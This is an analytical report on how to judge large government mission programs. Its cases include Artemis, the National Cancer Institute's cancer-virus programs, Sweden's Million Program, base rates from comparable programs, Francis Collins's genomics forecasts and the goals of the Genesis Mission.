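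NASA had planned to land astronauts on the Moon with Artemis III, but in February 2026 it turned that mission into a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II that April. In *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, Sauers (2026) reported that the docking test was about three months behind schedule by September. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called a launch in the summer of 2027 the "best-case scenario".

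A month later Isaacman said that the test was on track for that summer and the landing for 2028, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin will face off* (2026). The crew will practise docking with landers from both companies. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will not choose between the landers until tests make the choice obvious.

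NASA openly changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a docking test in Earth orbit. The test is sensible, since the Apollo 9 crew also tried out their lander in Earth orbit. But because the mission kept its name, the delay to the landing is easy to miss. If Artemis III flies in the summer of 2027, it will be close to the schedule NASA set in December 2024, but without the landing. An assessor should therefore track the landing itself and ignore the mission numbers.

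The measured delay also depends on the starting point. Since March 2019, the planned landing has slipped by four years in about seven and a half, or roughly half a year per year. If that rate continues, the remaining two years or so will take more than four, and astronauts will land in about 2031. But the landing has not slipped at all from the plan NASA had before March 2019.

Artemis never received enough funding to match its 2024 date. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars and projects about $105 billion for Artemis. Apollo's yearly funding rose tenfold in its first few years, to a peak of $42 billion. Artemis has averaged about $6 billion a year, and for most of the program that amount hardly changed, even when engineers ran into problems. About one in five NASA employees left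 in 2025, reducing the staff to about 14,000, the fewest since before Kennedy's speech.

Changes of plan have also been expensive. The February redesign sidelined Gateway, a planned space station in orbit around the Moon, in favour of a base on the surface. NASA's inspector general found that contracts for Artemis equipment the agency has since cancelled had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). The redesign may still save money if the equipment was no longer useful, but the $5.9 billion is part of the cost of returning to the Moon.

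### The search for human cancer viruses

Peyton Rous showed in 1911 that a virus could cause tumours in chickens, but few cancer researchers took an interest until 1953, when others confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that a virus caused leukaemia in mice. Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* reports that the institute then wanted to know whether viruses caused any human tumours and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who developed the polio vaccines, were among fifteen experts invited to discuss the question in September 1958. That year Congress added $1 million for the work to the institute's regular budget of $27.8 million.

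A larger effort, which became the Special Virus Cancer Program, began in 1964 with a budget of $10 million, according to *Special Virus-Cancer Program*, an article from the program's eighth year. Its managers borrowed planning methods from space and military programs. They relied heavily on contracts, which let them choose the work instead of leaving scientists to propose it. Baker recalls that cell lines had often been contaminated or mislabelled, and contractors now produced reliable ones, along with standard virus samples and antibodies. Baker later directed the whole institute, whose budget rose from $181 million to $378 million in his three years as director, according to The Cancer Letter.

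The search went badly. One laboratory examined cancer patients for evidence of adenoviruses, a common group of viruses that can cause tumours in newborn hamsters. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir by a scientist who took part, recounts that the results were negative and the team could not justify continuing. The team then switched to retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect.

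Scientists outside the program, and some inside the institute, also criticised how it was run. In 1973 the institute's advisory board appointed a nine-member committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder. The Cancer Letter reported in March 1974 that the committee wanted most of the research paid for by grants instead of contracts, more scientists involved, and different groups reviewing the work. The board agreed and chose three of its members to oversee the changes. The virus programs ended in 1978 without producing a vaccine. *Evidences Suggesting Involvement of Viruses in Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, a later review, concludes that the programs failed to identify human cancer viruses but produced fundamental knowledge about how cancer works.

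The most important part of that knowledge concerned *oncogenes*, genes that can make a cell cancerous. In 1969 two of the institute's scientists, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, suggested that people inherit such genes from ancient viruses and that radiation or chemicals can switch them on. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues in San Francisco showed that the cancer gene in Rous's chicken virus had come from normal chicken cells. Cancer could therefore start with damage to a cell's own genes, without any virus. BRAF, whose mutated form is the target of the melanoma drug vemurafenib, is an oncogene of this kind. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) argues that the virus programs contributed directly to the oncogene theory, even though the theory undermined the programs' basic assumption.

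Research on retroviruses also helped scientists find the cause of AIDS. In 1980 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the institute reported the first retrovirus known to infect people, HTLV-1, which causes a rare leukaemia. Gallo recalls in *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research* that the Journal of Virology immediately rejected the first major paper because its editor was sure that human retroviruses did not exist. Because of the work on HTLV-1, a few laboratories already knew how to look for such a virus when doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris found HIV in a patient's cells in 1983, and Gallo presented evidence in 1984 that it caused AIDS, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *When AIDS Was a Cancer*. These findings led to a test that made blood donations safer.

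It is hard to say how much of this the program caused. Much of the praise comes from people who ran it, including Baker and Frank Rauscher, who called oncogenes possibly one of its most important legacies. James Watson, a frequent critic of the War on Cancer, also thought the program's reputation as a failure was unfair. But the Paris team worked outside the program, and ordinary grants might have led to the same discoveries. The strongest case for crediting the program is probably the tools it supplied, because Baker says nobody else was providing them in the quantity and quality researchers needed.

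The original aim was also partly achievable. *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* dates the discovery of two high-risk papillomaviruses in cervical cancer to 1983, and American regulators approved a vaccine against them in 2006. The program had mostly studied other viruses. An assessor should record that it missed its goal and, separately, that its drift towards oncogenes and retroviruses was probably very valuable. An assessment in 1978 would have missed most of that value.

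### Sweden's Million Program

A program can also meet its original goal and still leave people arguing about whether it worked. In 1965 the government of Sweden, a country of about 7.5 million people, set out to end a long housing shortage by building a million dwellings in a decade. Builders had completed 1,006,000 by 1974.

Dan Hill, Mariana Mazzucato and others called the program "broadly successful" in *Designing Missions* (2022), a guide for Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency. They argued that the program deserved to be seen in the same light as Apollo, but acknowledged poor construction and too little attention to building communities.

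Henrekson and colleagues reply that the shortage continued because the government left its main cause, rent control, in place. Rent control holds rents below what people would pay, so more people look for flats than can find them, and builders learn less about what tenants want. About 20,000 flats stood empty in the early 1970s despite the shortage, and public money later helped pay for the demolition of many of the new buildings. Henrekson and colleagues also cite a 2015 police report, which found that most of the high-crime districts it examined were built during the program.

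Some of this evidence is weak. The empty flats equalled only 2 per cent of the number built, and suggest the shortage had eased in some places. The police report does not show that the buildings caused the crime, because cheap and unpopular housing tends to go to people who already have the fewest choices.

A bigger problem for the program's defenders is that most of its dwellings might have been built without it. Swedish builders completed about 87,000 dwellings in 1964, before the program began. At that pace they would have built 870,000 in the next ten years, so the program may have added fewer than 140,000. From the start, the government had also used a convenient measure, the number of dwellings built, although its aim was to end the shortage.

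### The wider case against missions, and the replies

Henrekson and colleagues believe that interest groups tend to capture missions. The firms, unions and researchers who stand to gain have the strongest reasons to lobby, and politicians get good publicity from a launch whatever happens later. When Brazil tried to revive its shipbuilding industry, unions helped steer support towards domestic suppliers that could not compete abroad. In the War on Cancer, according to Henrekson and colleagues, the search for profitable cures took priority over prevention, and researchers looking for viruses took a large share of the money.

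Mazzucato had rejected the theory behind this objection in *Mission Economy* (2021). She wrote that those who assume officials are self-interested had offered "no empirical evidence" and had ignored social and ethical motives. The Zinder committee's recommendations suggest that too few people did control the virus program's money. But that program still produced important science, and Apollo reached the Moon on time even though Webb had chosen the site of a space centre to please a powerful congressman. Capture can waste money and distort decisions without stopping a program from achieving something.

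Critics also object that governments often cannot see the obstacles until the work has begun, as with cancer in 1971. For problems too complex for a program like Apollo, Mazzucato recommends broader missions spanning many sectors. Under the OECD's design principles, managers should revise targets as they learn. The virus program supports both sides, since its planners were looking for the wrong viruses but its scientists were free to change direction. But managers can also use this freedom to escape any target, so they need to record every revision.

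Henrekson and colleagues chose their three historical cases because they considered them failed or overrated, so the cases can show how missions go wrong but not how often. They also judge the War on Cancer by the 1976 deadline, which was not in the National Cancer Act. The evidence does not justify their unqualified conclusion that missions cannot solve wicked problems.

Their argument about opportunity costs is stronger. They cite a review of 49 missions. Researchers had judged a third of these successful, but in none of those cases had they looked at actual costs or discussed other uses of the money. Mazzucato proposed judging a mission by one question: "Did we achieve it or not?" The Million Program passes that test and the cancer virus program fails it, but the test leaves out what the housing cost and what the virus researchers discovered.

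The critics have not done the full calculation either. They say that ending rent control would have been better than the Million Program and that more cancer money should have gone to prevention, but they do not estimate what these alternatives would have achieved.

### A checklist for changes of goal

An assessor who has kept a record of a program's original goals, such as the Genesis Mission's list of challenges, can see when they change. The questions below help to distinguish useful redirection from concealment. No single answer is decisive, because managers embarrassed by a failure may still be right to change course.

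| Question | Suggests useful redirection | Suggests concealment |
|---|---|---|
| When did managers announce the change? | Before the deadline, with reasons | After the deadline, or never |
| What prompted it? | A finding that others can check | A missed target or bad publicity |
| What happened to the old measure? | Reports give it beside the new one | Reports leave it out |
| Did the work change? | The projects or methods are different | The same projects have a new heading |
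| Who reviewed the change? | People with no stake in the money | Only people who receive the money |
| Can the new goal fail? | It has a measure and a date | Almost any result would count as success |
| Would the new goal deserve funding by itself? | It compares well with other uses of the money | The main argument is that the staff and equipment already exist |

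## Setting a base rate from comparable programs and earlier forecasts

Before forecasting a new program, an assessor needs to know how often similar programs have met their goals. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned this in the 1970s, when he and colleagues in Israel were writing a school textbook on decision-making. They expected to finish in about two years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. His own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, even though he already knew this. The book took eight years to finish.

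The comparable teams were a reference class, and the 40 per cent was a base rate only for whether a team would finish. Estimating whether anyone would use the finished book required a separate base rate.

### Choosing the class

Polio shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. In 1988 the World Health Organization's member states resolved to eradicate the disease by 2000, encouraged by the eradication of smallpox a decade earlier. But international campaigns had by then tried to eradicate five human diseases, and only the smallpox campaign had succeeded. The campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed, which gives a base rate of one in five.

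An advocate of polio eradication could fairly have objected that four of these programs were poor comparisons, since mosquitoes spread malaria and yellow fever, and doctors had no vaccine against hookworm or yaws. Excluding those four leaves only smallpox, which gives a success rate of 100 per cent based on a single case. Smallpox was also easier to contain than polio. Almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Fewer than one in a hundred polio infections cause paralysis, so the virus can spread for months before anyone notices.

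A narrow reference class contains programs more like the one being forecast, but fewer of them. The forecaster should choose the class by features that were visible when the programs began, such as the kind of goal and the state of the science, and should write down the selection rule before looking up the results. If two reasonable classes give different base rates, reporting both is better than picking one.

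Famous successes are a poor class because people remember them for having succeeded. Suppose half of all missions succeed, but researchers are four times as likely to write about a success as about a failure. If p is the true success rate and k is how many times likelier a success is to be studied, then

observed rate = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

With p at 0.5 and k at 4, the observed rate is 80 per cent.

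### Forty-nine missions in the literature

Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024) assembled the largest collection of cases in *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*. They searched for every paper with evidence about a particular mission and found 28 papers covering 49 missions. They relied on the papers' own descriptions to classify 29 missions as ongoing, 16 as successes and four as failures.

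Sixteen of the 20 finished missions succeeded. That is 80 per cent, the same rate as in the invented example, so the true rate could be much lower. Depending on how the 29 ongoing missions turn out, the success rate for all 49 could end up anywhere from 33 to 92 per cent. Only 25 of the missions had a deadline, so many of the others could continue indefinitely without counting as failures.

Batbaatar and colleagues warn that their collection probably overstates success, because failed programs leave fewer records and officials have reasons to play them down. Scholars also apply the word "mission" in retrospect to programs that turned out well, such as the green revolution in agriculture, which its founders had not called a mission.

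Very few of the 49 missions had a formal evaluation of whether they worked. None had a cost-benefit analysis, and nobody had estimated what the same money could have achieved elsewhere or what happened to the ideas each mission pushed aside. "Success" in this collection therefore means somebody described the mission as successful, which is much weaker evidence than a demonstrated benefit worth the cost. The missing evidence does not show that the missions failed. *How Fares the Entrepreneurial State?* (2024), a longer version of the review, covers 51 missions and has the same gap.

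One of the reviewers, Christian Sandström, co-wrote the critique of missions by Henrekson and colleagues, so readers might suspect the review of bias. But the OECD, which is much friendlier to missions, also calls the evidence on how well different designs work limited and anecdotal.

The review found more success among technological and agricultural missions than among those with broad social or ecological aims, as Richard Nelson's work would suggest. But technological missions can fail too. While NASA was preparing to land on the Moon, the American government also tried to introduce high-speed passenger trains between New York and Washington, but that project, the Metroliner, failed.

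### Seven programs with dated goals

A smaller sample allows a closer look at each case. The seven programs below range from vaccination campaigns to computing, and each had a public goal and a deadline that has passed.

| Program | Goal | Deadline | Technical result | Delivered benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | No more smallpox | Ten years from January 1967 | Reached in October 1977, about ten months late | Very large |
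| Fifth Generation computers (Japan) | Computers that reason and converse | About 1992 | Prototypes only | Little |
| Polio eradication | No more polio | 2000 | Missed, still unfinished | Very large |
| SunShot (US) | Solar power at competitive prices without subsidies | 2020 | Reached for large plants in 2017 | Moderate, and only partly due to the program |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | A simulated human brain | 2023 | Missed | Little so far |
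| National Alzheimer's plan (US) | Prevention and effective treatment | 2025 | Missed, though two drugs slow the disease | Small so far |
| Operation Warp Speed (US) | 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine | First doses by January 2021 | First doses on time, the rest by mid-2021 | Very large |

Smallpox was killing about two million people a year when the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign in 1967. The last naturally acquired case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

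Polio has nearly met the same end. The number of children it paralyses has fallen by 99 per cent since 1988, according to EMPHNET's *GPEI Releases 2026 Action Plan*. Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026) reports that cases in Pakistan fell from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025. But wild polio had caused 48 cases worldwide by 24 October 2026, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Most were in Afghanistan, which had 42, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan.

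The campaign's managers have also had to widen the goal, because the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine can regain its strength as it spreads among unvaccinated people. In 2022 the managers added ending the main vaccine-derived strain to the goal of ending the wild virus, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Sustaining a Polio free World* (2025). The deadline for both was 2026 until officials postponed it (Arab News, *More time and money needed to wipe out polio, global group says*). The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2024) now aims to certify the end of the wild virus by the end of 2027 and of the vaccine-derived strain by the end of 2029. Certification normally requires at least two years without a case, so the 2027 date already looks out of reach.

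Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent roughly $400 million on it over ten years. Its engineers built experimental machines with hundreds of processors that were good at logical inference, but they did not produce the computers described in the original announcement, which would converse and reason. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a specialised one.

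Henry Markram, who later founded the Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that scientists could build an artificial human brain within ten years. In 2014, a year after the project began, hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its direction. The project's managers then turned increasingly to brain atlases and shared computing tools, which researchers still use. This change of goal was sensible, but the project did not produce a simulated brain.

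The US Department of Energy's SunShot program, launched in 2011, set separate price targets for 2020: 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for large solar plants, 8 cents for commercial buildings and 10 cents for homes. The department announced in *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) that large plants had reached their target three years early. Commercial and home prices, at 11 and 16 cents, were still above the targets given in Wagman's *SunShot Price Targets Are Hit Three Years Early* (2017). They had started at 40 and 52 cents, according to the department's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade*, so each had fallen by about nine-tenths of the planned amount.

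It is unclear how much of this SunShot caused. In *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017), the department attributed the result largely to rapidly falling hardware costs. Chinese factories made most of the world's panels, and subsidies in Germany and elsewhere had created much of the early demand. Solar's share of American electricity rose from just over 1 per cent in 2017 to about 7 per cent in 2024.

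### Two official verdicts

Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, "with initial doses available by January 2021", according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. On that wording, the date applies only to the first doses, not to all 300 million. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, both about 95 per cent effective in trials, and Americans began receiving them on 14 December.

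Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021) treated the goal as all 300 million doses by January. By that standard, the 12.4 million shipped by 30 December would be a dismal result. Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, had encouraged that reading at the launch in May 2020, when he said he was confident of delivering "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year (WGCU, 2021). Companies had released 63.7 million by 31 January. Americans had received more than 300 million by the end of June 2021, about six months later than Slaoui forecast.

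The vaccines also took time to reach people after leaving the factory. Officials later set a goal of 20 million doses by the end of 2020. The Washington Times (2020) reported on 31 December that states had received 14 million doses but only 2.1 million people had received an injection.

Estimates of the benefit vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues later put the figure at about 2.5 million for the whole period to 2024. Both estimates cover every vaccine in every country. One of the first two American vaccines came from Pfizer and BioNTech, which took a large advance order from Warp Speed but no money for development. That vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time without the program, though perhaps in smaller quantities.

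The Alzheimer's plan had the opposite problem, because it set a clear date but no measure of success. In 2012 the government set out to "prevent and effectively treat" Alzheimer's and related dementias by 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conceded in its *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) that Alzheimer's is "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". The word "entirely" was not in the original goal, and it makes the shortfall sound smaller than it is. HHS cites two approved drugs, two blood tests that help with diagnosis, and more than 80 regions of the genome linked to the disease.

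The drugs help. In the main trial of one of them, lecanemab, patients declined 27 per cent more slowly over 18 months. But the difference was only 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Few people in 2012 would have called this effective treatment.

GAO's *National Alzheimer's Project*, from June 2026, reports that NIH spending on dementia research rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024. Yet HHS had never set near-term goals with measures and dates for the project as a whole. It used to publish targets for some activities but stopped in 2020, because the work was onerous and officials thought few people were interested. More than 100 drugs were in trials by 2025, so the spending may still produce results. HHS intends to revise the plan's goals during 2026.

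### What the rates can support

Two of the seven programs reached their technical goals on time: Warp Speed, if its deadline applies to the first doses, and SunShot, if it is judged by its target for large plants. A third, the smallpox program, reached its goal within a year after its deadline.

The rate for producing large benefits is higher than the rate for meeting goals. Smallpox eradication, the polio campaign and Warp Speed were followed by very large improvements in health, and SunShot is a fourth success if cheaper solar power counts. The polio campaign is the reason to keep the two rates separate, because it missed its goal by decades but still spared millions of children from paralysis. A large benefit can still fall short of the promised one. Three of the programs had a health benefit as their headline goal, and none delivered all of it by the deadline.

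| Result | Programs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical goal reached on time | 2 of 7 | 29% | 4–71% |
| Technical goal reached within a year of the deadline | 3 of 7 | 43% | 10–82% |
| Substantial benefit followed | 4 of 7 | 57% | 18–90% |

The last column gives the range of underlying success rates that would be statistically compatible with each result if the seven programs were a random sample, which they are not. All are well known, and people may have written about Warp Speed because it succeeded and about the Fifth Generation because it failed so publicly. The benefit figures also do not measure what each program caused.

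Adding Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the 1970 resolution to conquer cancer brings the technical success rate to four in ten, with an interval of 12 to 74 per cent. Ten cases are still too few to distinguish a success rate of one in five from one of two in three, but they are evidence against any sponsor's assumption that success by the deadline is nearly certain.

The pattern is clearer when the seven programs are sorted by the state of the science. For smallpox, polio, solar power and Covid-19, scientists already had a working product or a well-tested approach, and three of those four programs reached their goal within a year of the deadline. Nobody knew how to build a reasoning computer, simulate a brain or stop Alzheimer's disease, and all three programs missed their goals. This fits the earlier comparison of Apollo with the War on Cancer. However, anyone sorting the programs today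 knows the results, which may make gaps in the science easier to see where a program failed.

### Collins's patient and Collins's list

Forecasts by program leaders also have a track record. Francis Collins, who led the American part of the Human Genome Project, is a useful case because he made many predictions and gave dates for them.

*Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), a lecture given to Massachusetts doctors in May of that year, describes an imaginary medical visit in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests. They show that his risk is less than half the usual level for prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease, but 2.5 times the usual level for heart disease, four times for colon cancer and six times for lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, which bring his risk of heart disease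 down to normal. Learning his risk of lung cancer persuades him to join a support group, and he gives up smoking.

Around 2000 Collins also wrote a list of six predictions for 2010. He expected:

- genetic tests that predict a dozen conditions
- ways to reduce the risk for several of them
- many family doctors starting to practise genetic medicine
- wide availability of genetic testing for embryos, with fierce debate about its limits
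- an American ban on genetic discrimination
- continuing inequality in access

Collins reproduced the list in 2010 and judged that all six predictions had come true, "with some caveats".

In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), Michael Joyner, a doctor at the Mayo Clinic, and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth reviewed the advances that Collins, in his 1999 lecture, had expected the genome project to speed up. They found none fulfilled as he had described. Nobody had found a gene that raises the risk of lung cancer sixfold, and a review of 18 studies found that telling people about their genetic risks did not change their behaviour. Joyner and Paneth add that smoking itself multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 100, so smokers already had an excellent reason to stop.

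Both verdicts are defensible because they concern different promises. The list is mostly about what would be available. A test can be on sale without predicting much, and a family doctor can begin to practise genetic medicine without any patient living longer. The last two items are about law and inequality, and Congress did ban genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment in 2008. The lecture is a much better test of whether genomics delivered its benefit by 2010 because it described a patient whose health improves, and on that test Collins was wrong.

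Collins was also judging his own forecasts, and he conceded in the same article that most people's health care had hardly changed. But he had called John's case hypothetical and had warned in the lecture that new drugs and gene therapies would generally take many more years of research.

Joyner and Paneth overstated their case in places. They found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy "or any other public health measure", but a cure for a rare disease would barely change life expectancy, and drug overdoses were lowering it. They also called the effects of the new genetically based drugs for cystic fibrosis modest. Later that year American regulators approved Trikafta, a drug combination that greatly improves lung function and suits about 90 per cent of patients. Assessments of a technology can go out of date quickly, so they should be dated, as promises should.

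### The predictions for 2010 to 2040

Collins made further predictions for each decade up to 2040. GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, asked experts to assess them in 2021.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions | 2010 | Some successes in trials by then, but no American approval for an inherited disease until 2017 |
| A national coalition teaches doctors and nurses about genetics | 2010 | It ran out of money and closed in 2013, and many doctors remained unsure how to read genetic results |
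| Cancer treatment targets each tumour's molecular fingerprint | 2020 | Routine for some cancers, but not fully realised |
| Doctors check how a patient will respond to a drug before prescribing it | 2020 | Still relatively rare in 2021 |
| A complete genome costs less than $1,000 | 2030 | The company Illumina claimed this in 2014 |
| Scientists have catalogued the genes involved in ageing, and trials to extend lifespan are under way | 2030 | Open |
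| Gene therapies and gene-based drugs exist for most diseases | 2040 | Open |

Collins marked six of the predictions for 2010 as fulfilled, but not the one about gene therapy. Whether he was right depends on whether treatment in trials counts as success. Doctors had treated some children with severe immune deficiencies in trials before 2010, but patients outside trials had to wait. By the end of 2023, American regulators had approved gene therapies for haemophilia, sickle-cell disease and a form of muscular dystrophy. But there are thousands of genetic diseases, so approvals would have to come much faster to cover most of them by 2040.

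GEN concluded that the predictions had been fairly accurate overall, which seems generous. Several of its experts ran companies that stood to gain from the technology they were assessing. The head of a gene therapy company assessed gene therapy, and the expert on ageing had co-founded a company that sells supplements. The least favourable assessments, of doctors' training and drug-response testing, came from experts at a university and a children's hospital.

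The evidence for drug-response testing has since improved. Joyner and Paneth had cited trials in which genetic tests did not help doctors choose doses of the blood thinner warfarin. A European trial published in 2023 tested about 7,000 patients for variants in 12 genes. Side effects fell from about 28 to 21 per cent among patients whose results called for a different drug or dose, though the patients and doctors knew who had been tested, which may have influenced what they reported. The tests may still be useful, even though Collins expected too much of them by 2020.

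In 2021, Denny and Collins predicted in *Precision Medicine in 2030* that precision medicine, which tailors care to a patient's genes, surroundings and habits, would "continue to transform healthcare". The word "continue" implies that the transformation has already begun, which Joyner and Paneth dispute.

### Do costs fall faster, and use spread more slowly, than leaders expect?

Collins's record suggests that leaders underestimate how quickly a technology will get cheaper and overestimate how quickly doctors will use it. He expected the $1,000 genome to take thirty years. It took about fourteen by Illumina's figure, which assumed that a laboratory bought ten machines and kept them busy. SunShot also reached its cost target for large solar plants early, in six years instead of nine.

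The part of the pattern about costs does not always hold. Each Shuttle flight cost NASA roughly 20 to 30 times as much as it had forecast, even after allowing for inflation. Gene sequencing and solar panels are also among the most famous price falls of recent decades, so choosing them as examples repeats the mistake of choosing Apollo. In both cases, companies competed to sell a standard product in large numbers and could improve it with each new version. NASA had only a handful of Shuttles, and each needed months of work between flights.

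A forecaster can also learn from recent trends. By 2010 sequencing had become thousands of times cheaper, and Collins then expected the $1,000 genome within three to five years. Illumina announced it four years later. Solar prices were also falling quickly when SunShot began, whereas every missed cancer goal required deaths to fall faster than they had been.

A program can even fail because competing technology improves faster. Ordinary computers improved so quickly in the 1980s that they removed the main reason for buying Japan's specialised machines.

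The evidence on slow adoption is more consistent. Gene therapy, targeted cancer treatment, drug-response testing and doctors' training in genetics all missed Collins's dates or spread less than he predicted. But one person made all four predictions about one field, and the same obstacles, such as payment and training, held back several of them, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

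Covid-19 vaccines are a partial exception. Injections lagged badly behind deliveries in December 2020, but six months later Americans had received more than 300 million doses. The government had bought the vaccines in advance and offered them free, and most people wanted them urgently. Few medical technologies have all these advantages.

Collins explains his own record with what he calls the First Law of Technology: people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. The rule fits clinical use so far, but not the cost of sequencing, which fell faster than he had first predicted. The claim about long-term effects is impossible to refute without a date, since a forecaster can always say that the long term has not arrived. A forecast is easier to test if it gives separate dates by which a product will exist, reach a stated cost and be used by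 a stated share of patients.

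## Judging the goals of AI-for-science programs

The Genesis Mission is only a year old, so an assessor can settle the wording of its goals before anyone knows the results. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department, which has 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, hopes to use AI to speed up its own research and American science generally. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) names Apollo as the inspiration.

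### What the mission promised

The goal to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" comes from a press release the department issued at the launch, as Lindsay McKenzie of the American Institute of Physics reported at the time. The executive order does not include it. The goal dates from the first week, although Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, lists it among goals that officials added later.

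Officials have since varied what they mean to double. In March 2026 Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, spoke of the productivity and impact of research spending, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In June he spoke of "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", as quoted in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. The June target is much larger, and companies carry out most of that research. The department's Office of Science has about $8 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the total, so the department could transform its own laboratories without much effect on the national figure.

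The technical goal is clearer. Trump ordered the department to build a platform that joins supercomputers, federal data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem. Wilkinson reports that the department has unveiled the platform. Engineers know how to build most of its parts, so this goal does better on the readiness tests than the doubling goal, which depends on discoveries not yet made.

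The promised benefits, such as cheaper electricity and less dependence on foreign minerals, are among the 26 challenges the department published in February 2026. Gil has also set dates for three other goals: quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

### Money, partners and awards

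By November 2026 the mission had attracted many partners, but Congress had voted little money specifically for it.

| Source or use of money | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams building the platform | $320 million | Announced December 2025 |
| First call for projects on the challenges | $293 million | Projects selected from July 2026 |
| About 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Committed |
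| Companies | $2.5 billion | Committed, partly as computing time and access to AI models |
| New Office of AI and Quantum | $1.2 billion | Requested by the White House, rejected by both chambers |
| Senate draft budget for 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Awaiting a final deal |

These sums overlap, so they can't be added up. Wilkinson reports that the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December, and that Gil described the mission as "limited by funding".

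Gil said in June that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals, a record for it, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). That week Japan joined a $1 billion information-sharing partnership. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) gives the July results as 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. The largest, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. In October the department announced 12 larger awards totalling $159 million and six more small projects, and put the first year's total at 297 projects. It also announced $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

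The partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. Outside organisations contribute expertise or computing through a consortium, which grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November.

It is harder to tell how much of the work is new. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that the challenges drew largely on existing projects at the national laboratories, and that most of the early money came from the department's regular budget. The Biden administration had planned a similar AI program, so some of the work might have gone ahead under another president. According to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. To determine how much of the work is new, an assessor would need to compare the current list of projects with one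 from before November 2025.

The vocabulary has also changed. In July officials described "AI-driven" discovery, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) mostly uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Several of the projects still have "AI" in their titles, and the new name alone is not evidence of a new capability.

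### What would have to double

Productivity is output divided by input. Doubling it in ten years requires growth of 2^(1/10) − 1, or about 7.2 per cent a year. Measured growth depends on which output the department counts.

| Output per dollar | Baseline available? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Yes, from publication databases | AI makes it easy to write more papers that say less |
| Discoveries | No agreed count | Experts must decide what is important |
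| Products, such as approved drugs | Yes | Many products of research done now will arrive after 2035 |
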